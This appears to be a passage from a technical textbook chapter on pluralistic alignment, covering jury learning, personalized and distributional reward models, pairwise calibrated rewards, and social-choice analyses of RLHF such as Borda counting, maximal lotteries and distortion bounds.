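Suppose a moderator learns that 40% of raters would call a comment toxic. The moderator still doesn't know whether the 40% includes most of the people the comment attacks. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, address this by predicting how each individual rater would judge a new comment, and then letting the designer decide whose judgments count. The system works as follows:

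1. The designer describes who should fill each seat on a jury, usually of twelve. A seat can require one trait, such as being a woman, or several.
2. A model predicts how every rater in the dataset would rate the new comment.
3. The system draws raters at random to fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. For yes-or-no labels, it takes a majority vote.
4. It repeats the draw many times and returns the verdict of the median jury, along with the share of juries that reached each verdict.

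The prediction in step 2 resembles a film recommendation. A language model converts the comment into a list of numbers, and the system learns similar lists for each rater and each rater group. A neural network combines the three kinds of list. The group lists help when a rater has judged few comments, and the rater's own list captures how that person differs from the groups. A film service can usually use other viewers' ratings of a film, but nobody has rated the new comment, so the system relies on that comment's resemblance to ones the rater has already judged.

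Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments. Five raters scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4, and the 17,280 raters averaged about 31 ratings each. If every score of 1 or more counts as toxic, the raters disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time.

In the user study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for this task. Their juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White raters and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary raters in the dataset's default mix. The new juries changed the classification of 14% of items. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model trained on merged labels. The system also predicted the merged labels better, with an average error of 0.27 compared with 0.41.

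The 14% figure shows that the choice of raters matters for about one comment in seven, but not that the new verdicts suited the moderators' communities better. An error of 0.62 is large when a single point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". Taking the median jury limits the damage from a few badly modeled raters but, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, does less against errors that affect most jurors.

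One advantage of the method is that the designer has to choose the raters openly and can change them without collecting new data. A news site could reserve four of the twelve seats for women when an article concerns women's issues. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so the designer can see how much the verdict depends on the selection. The same controls would let a designer pack the jury, and Gordon and colleagues claim progress only "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

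### Personal weights on shared scoring functions

A developer could train a separate reward model for each person, but hardly anyone supplies enough ratings for that. Low-rank reward modeling reduces the amount needed by assuming that people differ in only a few ways. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes the method and builds on it. The developer learns a small number $K$ of scoring functions that all raters share, $v_1, \dots, v_K$, and gives rater $n$ a personal weight $w_{n,k}$ on each one. The rater's own reward model is the weighted sum:

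$$R_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\, v_k(x,y)$$

Suppose one shared function rewards detail, giving the long necklace answer 2 and the short one 0, and another rewards brevity, giving the long answer 0 and the short one 2. A rater who puts a weight of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on brevity scores the long answer 1.6 and the short one 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this rater has a 77% chance of choosing the long answer. For a rater with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the chance is 31%.

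Training finds the functions and the weights together by minimizing

$$-\sum_{(n,\,x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(R_n(x,y^+) - R_n(x,y^-)\big)$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, except that each comparison now applies to the scores of the person who made it, so the data must record who that was. Once the shared functions are fixed, a new person needs only $K$ weights, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them. The original method requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Freedman also allows negative weights, so that one person can dislike a quality that another likes.

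Freedman uses the personal models as a jury. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When society's values change, the developer recruits new people, fits their weights to the existing functions, and adds them to the jury, which takes far less work than retraining everything. The demonstration used simulated raters with 16th-, 20th- and 21st-century moral outlooks, so it shows that the parts of the method work together but not how real people's values would change.

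The saving depends on the shared functions covering whatever people care about. The original raters' comparisons determine those functions. If none of those raters cared whether an answer respected a religious custom, there may be no function for it, and then no set of weights can describe a newcomer who does care. More comparisons from the newcomer would not help unless the developer also retrained the functions.

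Combining several scoring functions doesn't necessarily tailor a reward model to individual people. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model with four "experts" on conflicting crowd judgments of simulated robot movements. The model weights the experts according to the movement alone, so each movement gets the same score whoever is watching. Policies trained with this model had the best average results in all three sets of tasks.

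### A range of scores for each answer

Suppose a chatbot helps high school students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. When comparing answers, these users prefer ones that leave out Pell Grants, which are US federal aid for low-income students. A standard reward model learns to score such answers higher. This helps most users slightly but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this example to explain hidden context, which is anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model. Here the hidden context is family income, but it could also be a rater's identity, mood or instructions.

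The same paper, which also proves that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, proposes a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simpler version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (not the logistic function of the earlier formulas). If a rater preferred answer $a$ to answer $b$, the loss for that comparison is

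$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a score drawn from $a$'s curve exceeds one drawn from $b$'s.

The model can't learn the spread from a single pair of answers. A 60–40 split on the necklace answers means the fraction is about 0.25, which could come from a small gap between narrow curves or a large gap between wide ones. The model has to learn the spread from how an answer fares against many others. Suppose an answer has a mean of 0 and faces a poor one with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the first answer's standard deviation is also 0.5, it should win 99.8% of the time. If its standard deviation is 3, it should win only 74% of the time, but it should also beat a very good answer with a mean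 of 2 26% of the time. Losing to worse answers and beating better ones is therefore evidence of a wide spread.

The loss treats the two scores as independent draws, which is a simplification because one person usually judges both answers. For example, someone who dislikes long answers will mark down both if both are long.

The categorical version predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. Because it doesn't assume a bell curve, an answer's score distribution can have two peaks, one from people who love it and one from people who hate it. The predicted chance that $a$ beats $b$ is the chance that $a$'s score is higher, plus half the chance that the scores are equal.

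More data won't make these spreads vanish, because they represent differences between contexts and not a shortage of ratings. They also give a summary measure for a whole dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathrm{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from hidden context, so a lower $r^2$ means that hidden context accounts for more of the variation.

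### What the distributional experiment tested

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's 2022 helpful-and-harmless comparisons. For half the pairs, raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labeling which instruction applied to each pair. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, which is how often a model's preference matched the raters' choice on the helpfulness test set.

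| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

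The risk-averse rows rank answers by a pessimistic score, the value an answer's score falls below only 1% of the time. One of the prompts asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Suppose the harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is very helpful by one standard and bad by the other. A refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer ranks higher by mean, but the refusal ranks higher by pessimistic score, with −0.2 against −2.7.

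In the best result, the reward model chose the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, down from 25.1%, while its helpfulness accuracy fell by two points. Without risk aversion, both distributional models chose the harmful answer *more* often than the standard model did. The improvement came from treating disagreement as a warning, which is reasonable for a stop sign but less so for a joke. A developer who scored jokes this way would favor the ones that nobody minds, and a small group with strong objections could veto the rest. These percentages describe a reward model choosing between prepared answers, not a chatbot trained on that reward.

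The $r^2$ figures suggest that the models detected the mixture. In the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the combined data in the first version and the harmlessness data alone in the second both gave 0.53, a developer can compare datasets only within one version.

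This experiment gives limited support for keeping raters' answers because the hidden context was the labeling objective, not who the rater was. The researchers knew in advance that the data combined two conflicting instructions. Differences between people who follow the same instruction may be smaller or harder to separate, and the experiment doesn't show that the method would find them.

### Reward functions that split as the raters do

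A range of scores shows that people disagree about an answer, but it doesn't describe a consistent point of view that a language model could adopt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2025 paper, replace the single reward function with a weighted set of them. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of functions that rank one higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the necklace answers, functions with 60% of the weight should rank A first. The developer measures the error as

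$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big]$$

where $p^*$ is the raters' share and $\hat p$ the functions' share, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers.

Matching one pair is trivial. The difficulty is that each function has to give a consistent ranking of all the answers to every prompt, and finding an exact match is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. An approximate match needs surprisingly few functions, however. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number required grows only in proportion to one over the permitted error, however many raters there are. Their training procedure adds functions one at a time:

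1. Train a reward model to match the vote shares as closely as it can.
2. For each pair, subtract the share that the current set predicts from the real one.
3. Train another reward model on these remainders.
4. Add it to the set, adjust all the weights to reduce the error, and go back to step 2.

After the first round, the set contains one function. If it ranks A above B, the predicted share for A is 100% but the actual share is 60%, so the remainder is −0.4. This pushes the next function toward ranking B first. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the two functions together match the vote.

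The researchers tried this on four datasets, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and one that used computer-generated scores instead of human raters. On new prompts, two to four functions matched the vote shares better than any single function could, and the gains tapered off at around six. The single function in this comparison always sides with the majority, so its error on a 60–40 pair is 0.16. A Bradley-Terry model can also express a 60–40 split as a probability, but the comparison does not count this. Halpern and colleagues count only rankings because the ranking largely determines what a language model will write after training, as it did when strong optimization turned a small gap in favor of the long necklace answer into near-certainty.

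They also found that the functions ranked answers differently. On MultiPref, the correlations between their rankings ran from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But training each function on its predecessors' errors will produce different rankings whether those errors reflect tastes or noise, so nobody knows whether each function corresponds to a view that some people hold.

A developer would train a separate language model on each function. The system could then show several answers side by side, let users pick the model they like, or choose a model at random for each request, with probability proportional to its weight. Random choice would give the long necklace answer about 60% of the time. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

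### Objections about the data

A person's 31 ratings may be too few to distinguish their convictions from temporary lapses. Yuan and colleagues note that a rater may judge the same pair differently on two occasions, and a personal model could learn these inconsistencies as preferences. Jury learning and low-rank models also use information from other raters, which helps to the extent that people resemble one another. Pairwise calibration doesn't model individuals, but it needs several ratings per item, which are also scarce. With four raters, a pair on which the public is evenly divided will get a unanimous vote one time in eight. Halpern and colleagues show that this sampling error adds the same expected amount to every set's measured error, so it doesn't favor the wrong set on average, but it makes a small dataset less informative.

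Many datasets no longer record who gave which rating. This rules out jury learning and low-rank models, but not distributional models or pairwise calibration, which don't use raters' identities. Those methods still can't recover the missing information. Suppose half the public ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is nobody's favorite. If half instead rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair still splits 50–50, but B is the favorite of half the public. Without rater identities, no number of pairwise comparisons can distinguish these two populations. A calibrated set of functions may therefore match the split on every pair and still misrepresent how people rank the answers. Developers could avoid part of this problem by asking raters to rank several answers at once, and most of the rest by keeping an anonymous code for each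 rater.

Reserving a jury seat for "a woman" risks assuming that women agree, so Gordon and colleagues built their system to model individuals, draw different members of a group each time, and show the designer where each juror stands within the group's range of opinion. The designer still allots seats by recorded traits, however, and Halpern and colleagues point to evidence that people who match on all of them can disagree sharply. Small groups pose a further problem. Since a jury can't be more than 100% non-binary, a 31.5-fold increase implies that non-binary raters had at most about 3% of the influence in the original mix. A jury that gives them several seats relies heavily on a small part of the pool, and on how well the model predicts their ratings.

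### How far to personalize

If people want different things, a developer could learn a separate reward for each user. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. A model trained on merged preferences fits a user poorly on tone, detail and formality if that user is in the minority on all three. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized writing and classification, and calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning some users gain and none lose.

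That is plausible for the necklace answers, because giving one user a short reply doesn't prevent another from getting a long one. It doesn't apply to a toxic comment on a public forum, which moderators either remove for everyone or leave up. Jury learning was designed for such decisions, and personal models can only supply the votes.

The more serious objection is that some preferences are harmful, and a personal model would reinforce them. It would give more flattery to someone who likes it and fluent arguments for a conspiracy theory to someone who enjoys it. Gârbacea accepts that personalized systems could trap people in filter bubbles, where they see only views they already hold, and could entrench their values by removing any reason to reconsider them. A system that has learned a user's weaknesses could also exploit them, and might infer private facts, such as political views or health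 conditions, from seemingly innocent choices of style.

As a remedy, Gârbacea proposes personalizing within limits. Tone, length, format and technical level can vary freely because they mostly affect the user alone. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that harms other people should be the same for everyone. For value-laden and emotionally charged subjects, which fall in between, Gârbacea would allow personalization only if users can see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Common limits would also address critics' concern that nobody could audit or regulate a system that behaves differently for each user.

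This works well in easy cases, but raters disagree about where the limits lie, such as whether an offensive joke harms anyone besides the person who asked for it. Somebody has to set one limit for all users, which again means combining conflicting judgments. Gârbacea suggests settling the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, but doesn't say how to reach a decision if people still disagree at the end.

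Not personalizing also has drawbacks. Gârbacea cites an experiment in which essays that stayed neutral on a contested question became nearly 70% more common after people had used language models extensively, and takes this as a sign that training on merged preferences makes opinions more alike. Halpern and colleagues prefer to let users choose from a handful of reward functions, partly because full personalization could create echo chambers. They also show how a developer can remove functions that disagree too often with the population while keeping the rest nearly calibrated. This guarantee is weak where opinion is most divided. On MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even a function that always sided with the majority would disagree with a randomly chosen rater 37% of the time. The theorem treats a function as an outlier only if it disagrees more than twice as often as the best one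 possible, which here means more than 74% of the time. Because the test measures how rare a function's preferences are rather than how harmful, a common prejudice would pass it and an unusual but harmless taste might not.

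## The view that combining ratings is a vote

Even when each rater has a separate model, a developer still needs a rule for combining the models' outputs into one decision. Social choice theorists, who study how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, have compared such rules since Condorcet's time. Several researchers now apply the theory to RLHF, and argue that a developer who fits one reward model to many people's comparisons has already held a vote. The fitting procedure is one way of counting the votes, and another way could produce a different chatbot.

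The counting rule therefore needs a justification, and the original purpose of RLHF doesn't provide one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that methods like RLHF assume a single representative user whose choices are consistent apart from some noise. When a developer applies these methods to a divided population, the reward model describes a "mythical" user, and training then optimizes for that user's preferences. How well the result serves real users depends on how their votes were combined when the reward model was fitted.

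### How a reward model counts votes

Bradley-Terry fitting follows the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French contemporary of Condorcet. Under this rule, an option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another option, and the option with the most points wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks answers in the same order under three conditions. The data must be unlimited and cover every pair of answers equally often, the model must be flexible enough to give each answer any score, and the loss must have a minimum. (A small penalty on large scores guarantees the last condition.)

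The proof uses the fact that at the minimum, no small change to a single score can reduce the loss. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $c$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(a)$ to zero, and leaving out the penalty, gives

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The right side adds up $a$'s vote shares against all its rivals, which is its Borda count divided by the number of voters. The left side adds up the shares that the model predicts. Fitting therefore makes the two totals match for every answer, but it doesn't force the shares for individual pairs to match. If $a$ has a higher score than $b$, the model predicts that $a$ does better than $b$ against every third answer and wins more than half the votes against $b$. The left side is then larger for $a$ than for $b$, so the right side must be too, and $a$ has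 the higher Borda count. Equal scores likewise give equal totals, so the order by score always agrees with the order by Borda count. The penalty adds a term to the left side that also rises with the score, so the argument still holds.

In some cases the rule is harmless. An answer's utility to a person is a number for how much that person benefits from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks answers by average utility if each rater's utility for an answer equals the population average plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. This is close to what the error view assumes, so people who hold that view have little reason to worry about voting rules. Problems arise when people disagree much more about some answers than about others.

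Real data also do not meet the theorem's conditions. If some answers appear in comparisons more often than others, wins against the common answers count for more. A developer therefore influences the result by choosing which answers to show raters.

### When the majority's favorite loses

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five voters and three colors. Two voters rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats red by 3–2 and green by 3–2, so a majority prefers it to each rival. The Borda count nevertheless picks red:

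| Color | Points from the two | Points from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Red wins because all five voters prefer it to green. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes scores red 0.31 above blue and blue 1.24 above green. It therefore predicts that red gets 58% of the votes against blue, when it actually gets 40%, and 82% against green, when it actually gets 100%. No set of scores can match all three pairs. The two errors cancel because the fitted scores match each option's total votes across its pairs, and red's total is the highest.

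Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider four:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone who compares two answers prefers the same one, that answer ranks higher.
- *Majority consistency*: if more than half the voters have the same favorite, it comes first.
- *Condorcet consistency*: if an answer beats every other answer in a majority vote, taken one at a time, it comes first. Such an answer is called a Condorcet winner.
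- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority votes on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, the rule returns that ranking.

With complete rankings, the Borda count satisfies only Pareto optimality. In the color example it violates the other three, because blue is the favorite of three of the five voters and beats both rivals. Even Pareto optimality can fail if the reward model is too simple. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues that a reward model whose score is a linear function of its parameters may rank an answer below one that everybody likes less.

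Maura-Rivero and colleagues add a further axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice between two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Without green, blue beats red by 3–2 and the reward model ranks blue first. Adding green reverses the model's ranking of red and blue, although green is nobody's favorite and no voter has changed their mind about the other two. For a chatbot, raters' comparisons with a third answer, which it may never give, can change which of two good answers it gives.

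Voters can also manipulate the Borda count by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. Suppose that two of the three blue voters claim to prefer green to red. Red's total falls from 7 to 5, green's rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. The two voters get their favorite by lying only about how they rank the other two colors. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that every deterministic rule under which at least three options can win is open to some manipulation of this kind, unless one voter decides everything. To manipulate the result, a rater paid by the task would need to know the other raters' opinions and care about the outcome, so manipulation is probably a greater danger where organized users can vote in large numbers, as on a public website.

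### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Replacing the Borda count with majority votes raises a difficulty that Condorcet noticed. Suppose Ana ranks three colors red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. No color is a Condorcet winner, and no set of scores can reproduce the cycle, because red's score would have to be higher than itself.

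A maximal lottery handles both situations. It gives each option a probability of being chosen. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each pick an option in secret, and the player whose option gets more votes from the population wins the difference. A player who picks options with these probabilities cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1. In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, which has the same structure as rock, paper, scissors, each color gets a probability of one third.

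Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend this rule partly because of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no way of combining complete rankings into a group ranking satisfies both Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives unless one person's preferences always prevail. But a rule that returns probabilities can satisfy adapted versions of Arrow's conditions, and Brandl and Brandt showed in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only rule that does.

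Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. The method estimates, for any two answers, the share of people who would prefer the first, rather than scoring each answer separately. It uses these estimates to train a language model to write answers that people would prefer to those of an opponent, another language model trained toward the same goal. Training ends when neither model can gain by changing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that without a penalty for drift, the result is the maximal lottery. This still holds when some people are indifferent, provided that they choose between the two answers at random. It would not hold if they habitually picked whichever answer appeared first, so the developer should randomize the order.

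The researchers tested the two methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, by asking it for its favorite color. Each training set held 2,048 simulated comparisons. With the five voters' preferences over three colors, the model trained by standard RLHF answered "red" almost every time, and the model trained by a self-play method from the Nash family answered "blue". With green removed, both answered "blue". When the preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each color about a third of the time, and the RLHF model settled on green by chance during training. The experiment confirms that the theory carries over to an actual training run. It doesn't measure how often real preferences look like this, because the researchers chose the preferences to produce these results.

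A maximal lottery does not represent raters in proportion to their numbers. When three raters prefer the long necklace answer and two prefer the short one, the maximal lottery gives the long one every time. Choosing at random from a calibrated set of reward functions would give the long one about 60% of the time. Maximal lotteries randomize only when majorities conflict with each other, and a minority that is outvoted on every question never gets the answer it prefers.

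### When the majority has less at stake

The chatbot that helps students apply to college shows a different failure. Suppose that 80% of its users lose 1 unit of utility when an answer includes information about federal grants, and that the other 20%, who need the grants, gain 10 units. (Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the situation but don't quantify the benefits.) Including the information raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 units. But if every user votes for the answer they prefer, 80% vote against including it.

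With only two answers, the Borda count, majority voting and maximal lotteries all select the answer that leaves out the grants. In the color example, the votes showed that a majority preferred blue, but the Borda count made poor use of that information, so a better counting rule can fix the result. A better rule can't fix the result in the grant example, because the votes don't record how much each person stood to gain or lose.

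More votes won't help either. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everybody. If a second answer is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, it is better by 1 on average. If it is instead worth 1 to one half and −3 to the other, it is worse by 1 on average. The vote is 50–50 in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these two cases to prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Asking people to rate the benefit of each answer would avoid the problem in theory, because a model fitted to those ratings by least squares converges on their average.

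Whether the average is the right target is a separate question. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's own ranking, and averages the percentiles. Someone who gains enormously from an answer can only rank it first, which counts no more than a first place from anyone else. This is a defect for the student who needs a grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". If a tenth of users were desperate for a chatbot to insult some group, a rule that weighted preferences by intensity might let them prevail over a mildly opposed majority.

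It is also hard in practice to measure how much people care. Saying that one student gains 10 units and another loses 1 assumes a common scale for different people's benefits, and there is no agreed way to measure benefits on such a scale. If a developer asked people how much they cared, anyone who wanted to win would exaggerate. Giving each person one vote avoids both problems by ignoring intensity. A distributional reward model could show that people's scores for the grant answer vary widely, but it learns from the same comparisons, so it can't reliably recover the average either.

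### How much utility voting can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, which they adapt from earlier work on elections:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility that the method achieves}}$$

A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means it might achieve only half the best average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1. Each person $i$ chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring $A$ to $B$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u_i(A)-u_i(B))\big)$. This $\beta$, which is unrelated to the one in the RLHF objective, controls how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. Gölz and colleagues call it a temperature, although choices become less noisy as it rises.

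The assumption makes the problem easier, because people who barely care will often vote against their own preference. Suppose the utilities in the grant example are divided by 10, so that leaving out the grants is worth 0.1 to each of the 80% and including them is worth 1 to each of the 20%. If everyone always votes for the answer they prefer, the grants get 20% of the vote. At $\beta = 10$ they get 42%, because many of the 80% are nearly indifferent. At $\beta = 5$ the vote is almost exactly tied, and at $\beta = 2$ the grants win with 54%. Noise in individual choices therefore carries some information about how strongly people care.

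It doesn't carry enough. Suppose the chatbot could give a thousand different answers, only one of which mentions grants. The 80% get 0.1 from each of the other answers and nothing from that one, and the 20% get 1 from that one and nothing from the others. At $\beta = 5$, every pair of answers splits about 50–50, so the votes give no clue to which answer is special. A voting rule will almost certainly choose one of the others, for an average utility of 0.08 instead of 0.20. That is a loss by a factor of 2.5. By making the minority smaller and the majority's stake smaller still, Gölz and colleagues raise the factor to

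$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.53 at $\beta = 5$. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility, however many people vote.

The formula comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest where the two utilities are equal, so a small advantage in utility adds more votes for its size than a large one. At $\beta = 5$, a tiny advantage adds 1.25 votes per unit of utility, which is 2.53 times the 0.493 votes per unit added by the largest possible advantage.

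| $\beta$ | Chance that someone picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best distortion any rule can guarantee | Proven ceiling for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. Its output wins at least half the votes against any permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. At $\beta = 5$, a policy's vote share exceeds one half by at most 1.25 times its own average utility minus 0.493 times its rival's. Since the Nash policy's share is at least one half, the best policy's average utility is at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times the Nash policy's.

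RLHF without a drift penalty chooses the Borda winner. Its distortion is always higher than the best possible, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning. The upper bound in the table comes from applying the same argument twice, so the true distortion may be lower.

A limit on drift can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, which we can illustrate at $\beta = 5$. For 97% of users, answer C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2, and B is worth 0. For the other 3%, B is worth 1 and the others 0. C wins nearly all its comparisons, but B beats it slightly more often than A does (3.6% of the time against 3.2%) because the 3% strongly prefer B to C. If almost all the comparisons involve C, the reward model will score B above A. If the starting model also almost never writes C, the limit on drift lets training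 shift only between A and B. RLHF then favors B, with an average utility of 0.03, over A, with 0.19. Nash learning favors A, because A gets 71% of the votes when compared directly with B. In cases like this, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no upper limit if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both situations.

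This result depends on the raters mostly seeing an answer that the starting model hardly ever writes. Developers usually draw the answers from the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. They are more worried about public leaderboards such as LMArena, which ranks chatbots by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes. Visitors bring very different tasks, and the site shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so the choice of pairs affects the ranking. The top chatbot could in principle be far less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

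### The case for majority labels

These bounds all describe the worst possible population, and results may be much better for real ones. Xiao and colleagues look for an assumption that would explain why RLHF has worked well in practice despite failing most of the axioms. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of answers to a prompt, since a second rating would double the cost. Every recorded vote share is then 0% or 100%, and an answer's Borda count is the number of comparisons it won, so an answer that won all of them must come first. Under this assumption, they prove that standard RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

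The theorem is correct, but it explains less than it seems to, because the "majority" on each pair is now a single person. Suppose we draw one of the five color voters at random for each pair. Red always beats green and beats blue 40% of the time, so it wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. Blue wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and in the remaining 24% of cases the records form a cycle. RLHF will pick the winner in the records, which is more often red than blue. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts with different raters. If it averages over them, it will approximate the population's vote shares and so rank the options by Borda count again.

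For data with several ratings per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose keeping only the majority label. This practice erased the 3–2 split on the necklace answers, but it has an advantage here. If each pair enters the loss once, with its majority label, every vote share again becomes 0% or 100%. By the Borda theorem, the reward model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, which is known as the Copeland rule. Blue beats two colors, red beats one and green beats none, so blue comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that this version of RLHF satisfies all four of their axioms.

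Majority labels can also raise average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and answer C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. The majority votes give the same order, since A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. But the Borda count, which adds up each answer's vote shares, puts B first with 130% to A's 120%. Training on majority labels would put A first, which counts against the view that merging votes can only lose something.

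The proof assumes that every rater gives a complete and consistent ranking of all the answers, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Few datasets come close to meeting these assumptions. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, raters compare answers in pairs. When a prompt has only two answers, no third answer can distort the count, so the Borda count and the majority agree on which is better, and the majority label only discards the margin. The theorem also concerns the majority of the raters, which may differ from the majority of the public when the pool is small.

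None of this helps the students who need grants. Leaving out the grants is the Condorcet winner, so Condorcet consistency requires the chatbot to leave them out. Majority labels also remove the weak evidence of how strongly users care, which Gölz and colleagues rely on. At $\beta = 10$, the grants would get 42% of the vote instead of 20%, because many high-income users hardly care. Both splits produce the same label once the votes are merged into a majority label.

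Xiao and colleagues also propose another axiom, preference matching, which majority labels violate. Under this axiom, if three people prefer one of two answers and two prefer the other, the model should give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, since always giving the first would ignore the minority entirely. A reward model fitted to all the votes can meet this requirement whenever a Bradley-Terry model fits them exactly, but one fitted to majority labels can't, because those labels don't distinguish a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 vote. A developer therefore has to decide whether the chatbot should always give the winning answer or give each answer in proportion to its votes, and the axioms for choosing a winner can't settle that.

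### Guarantees for each group

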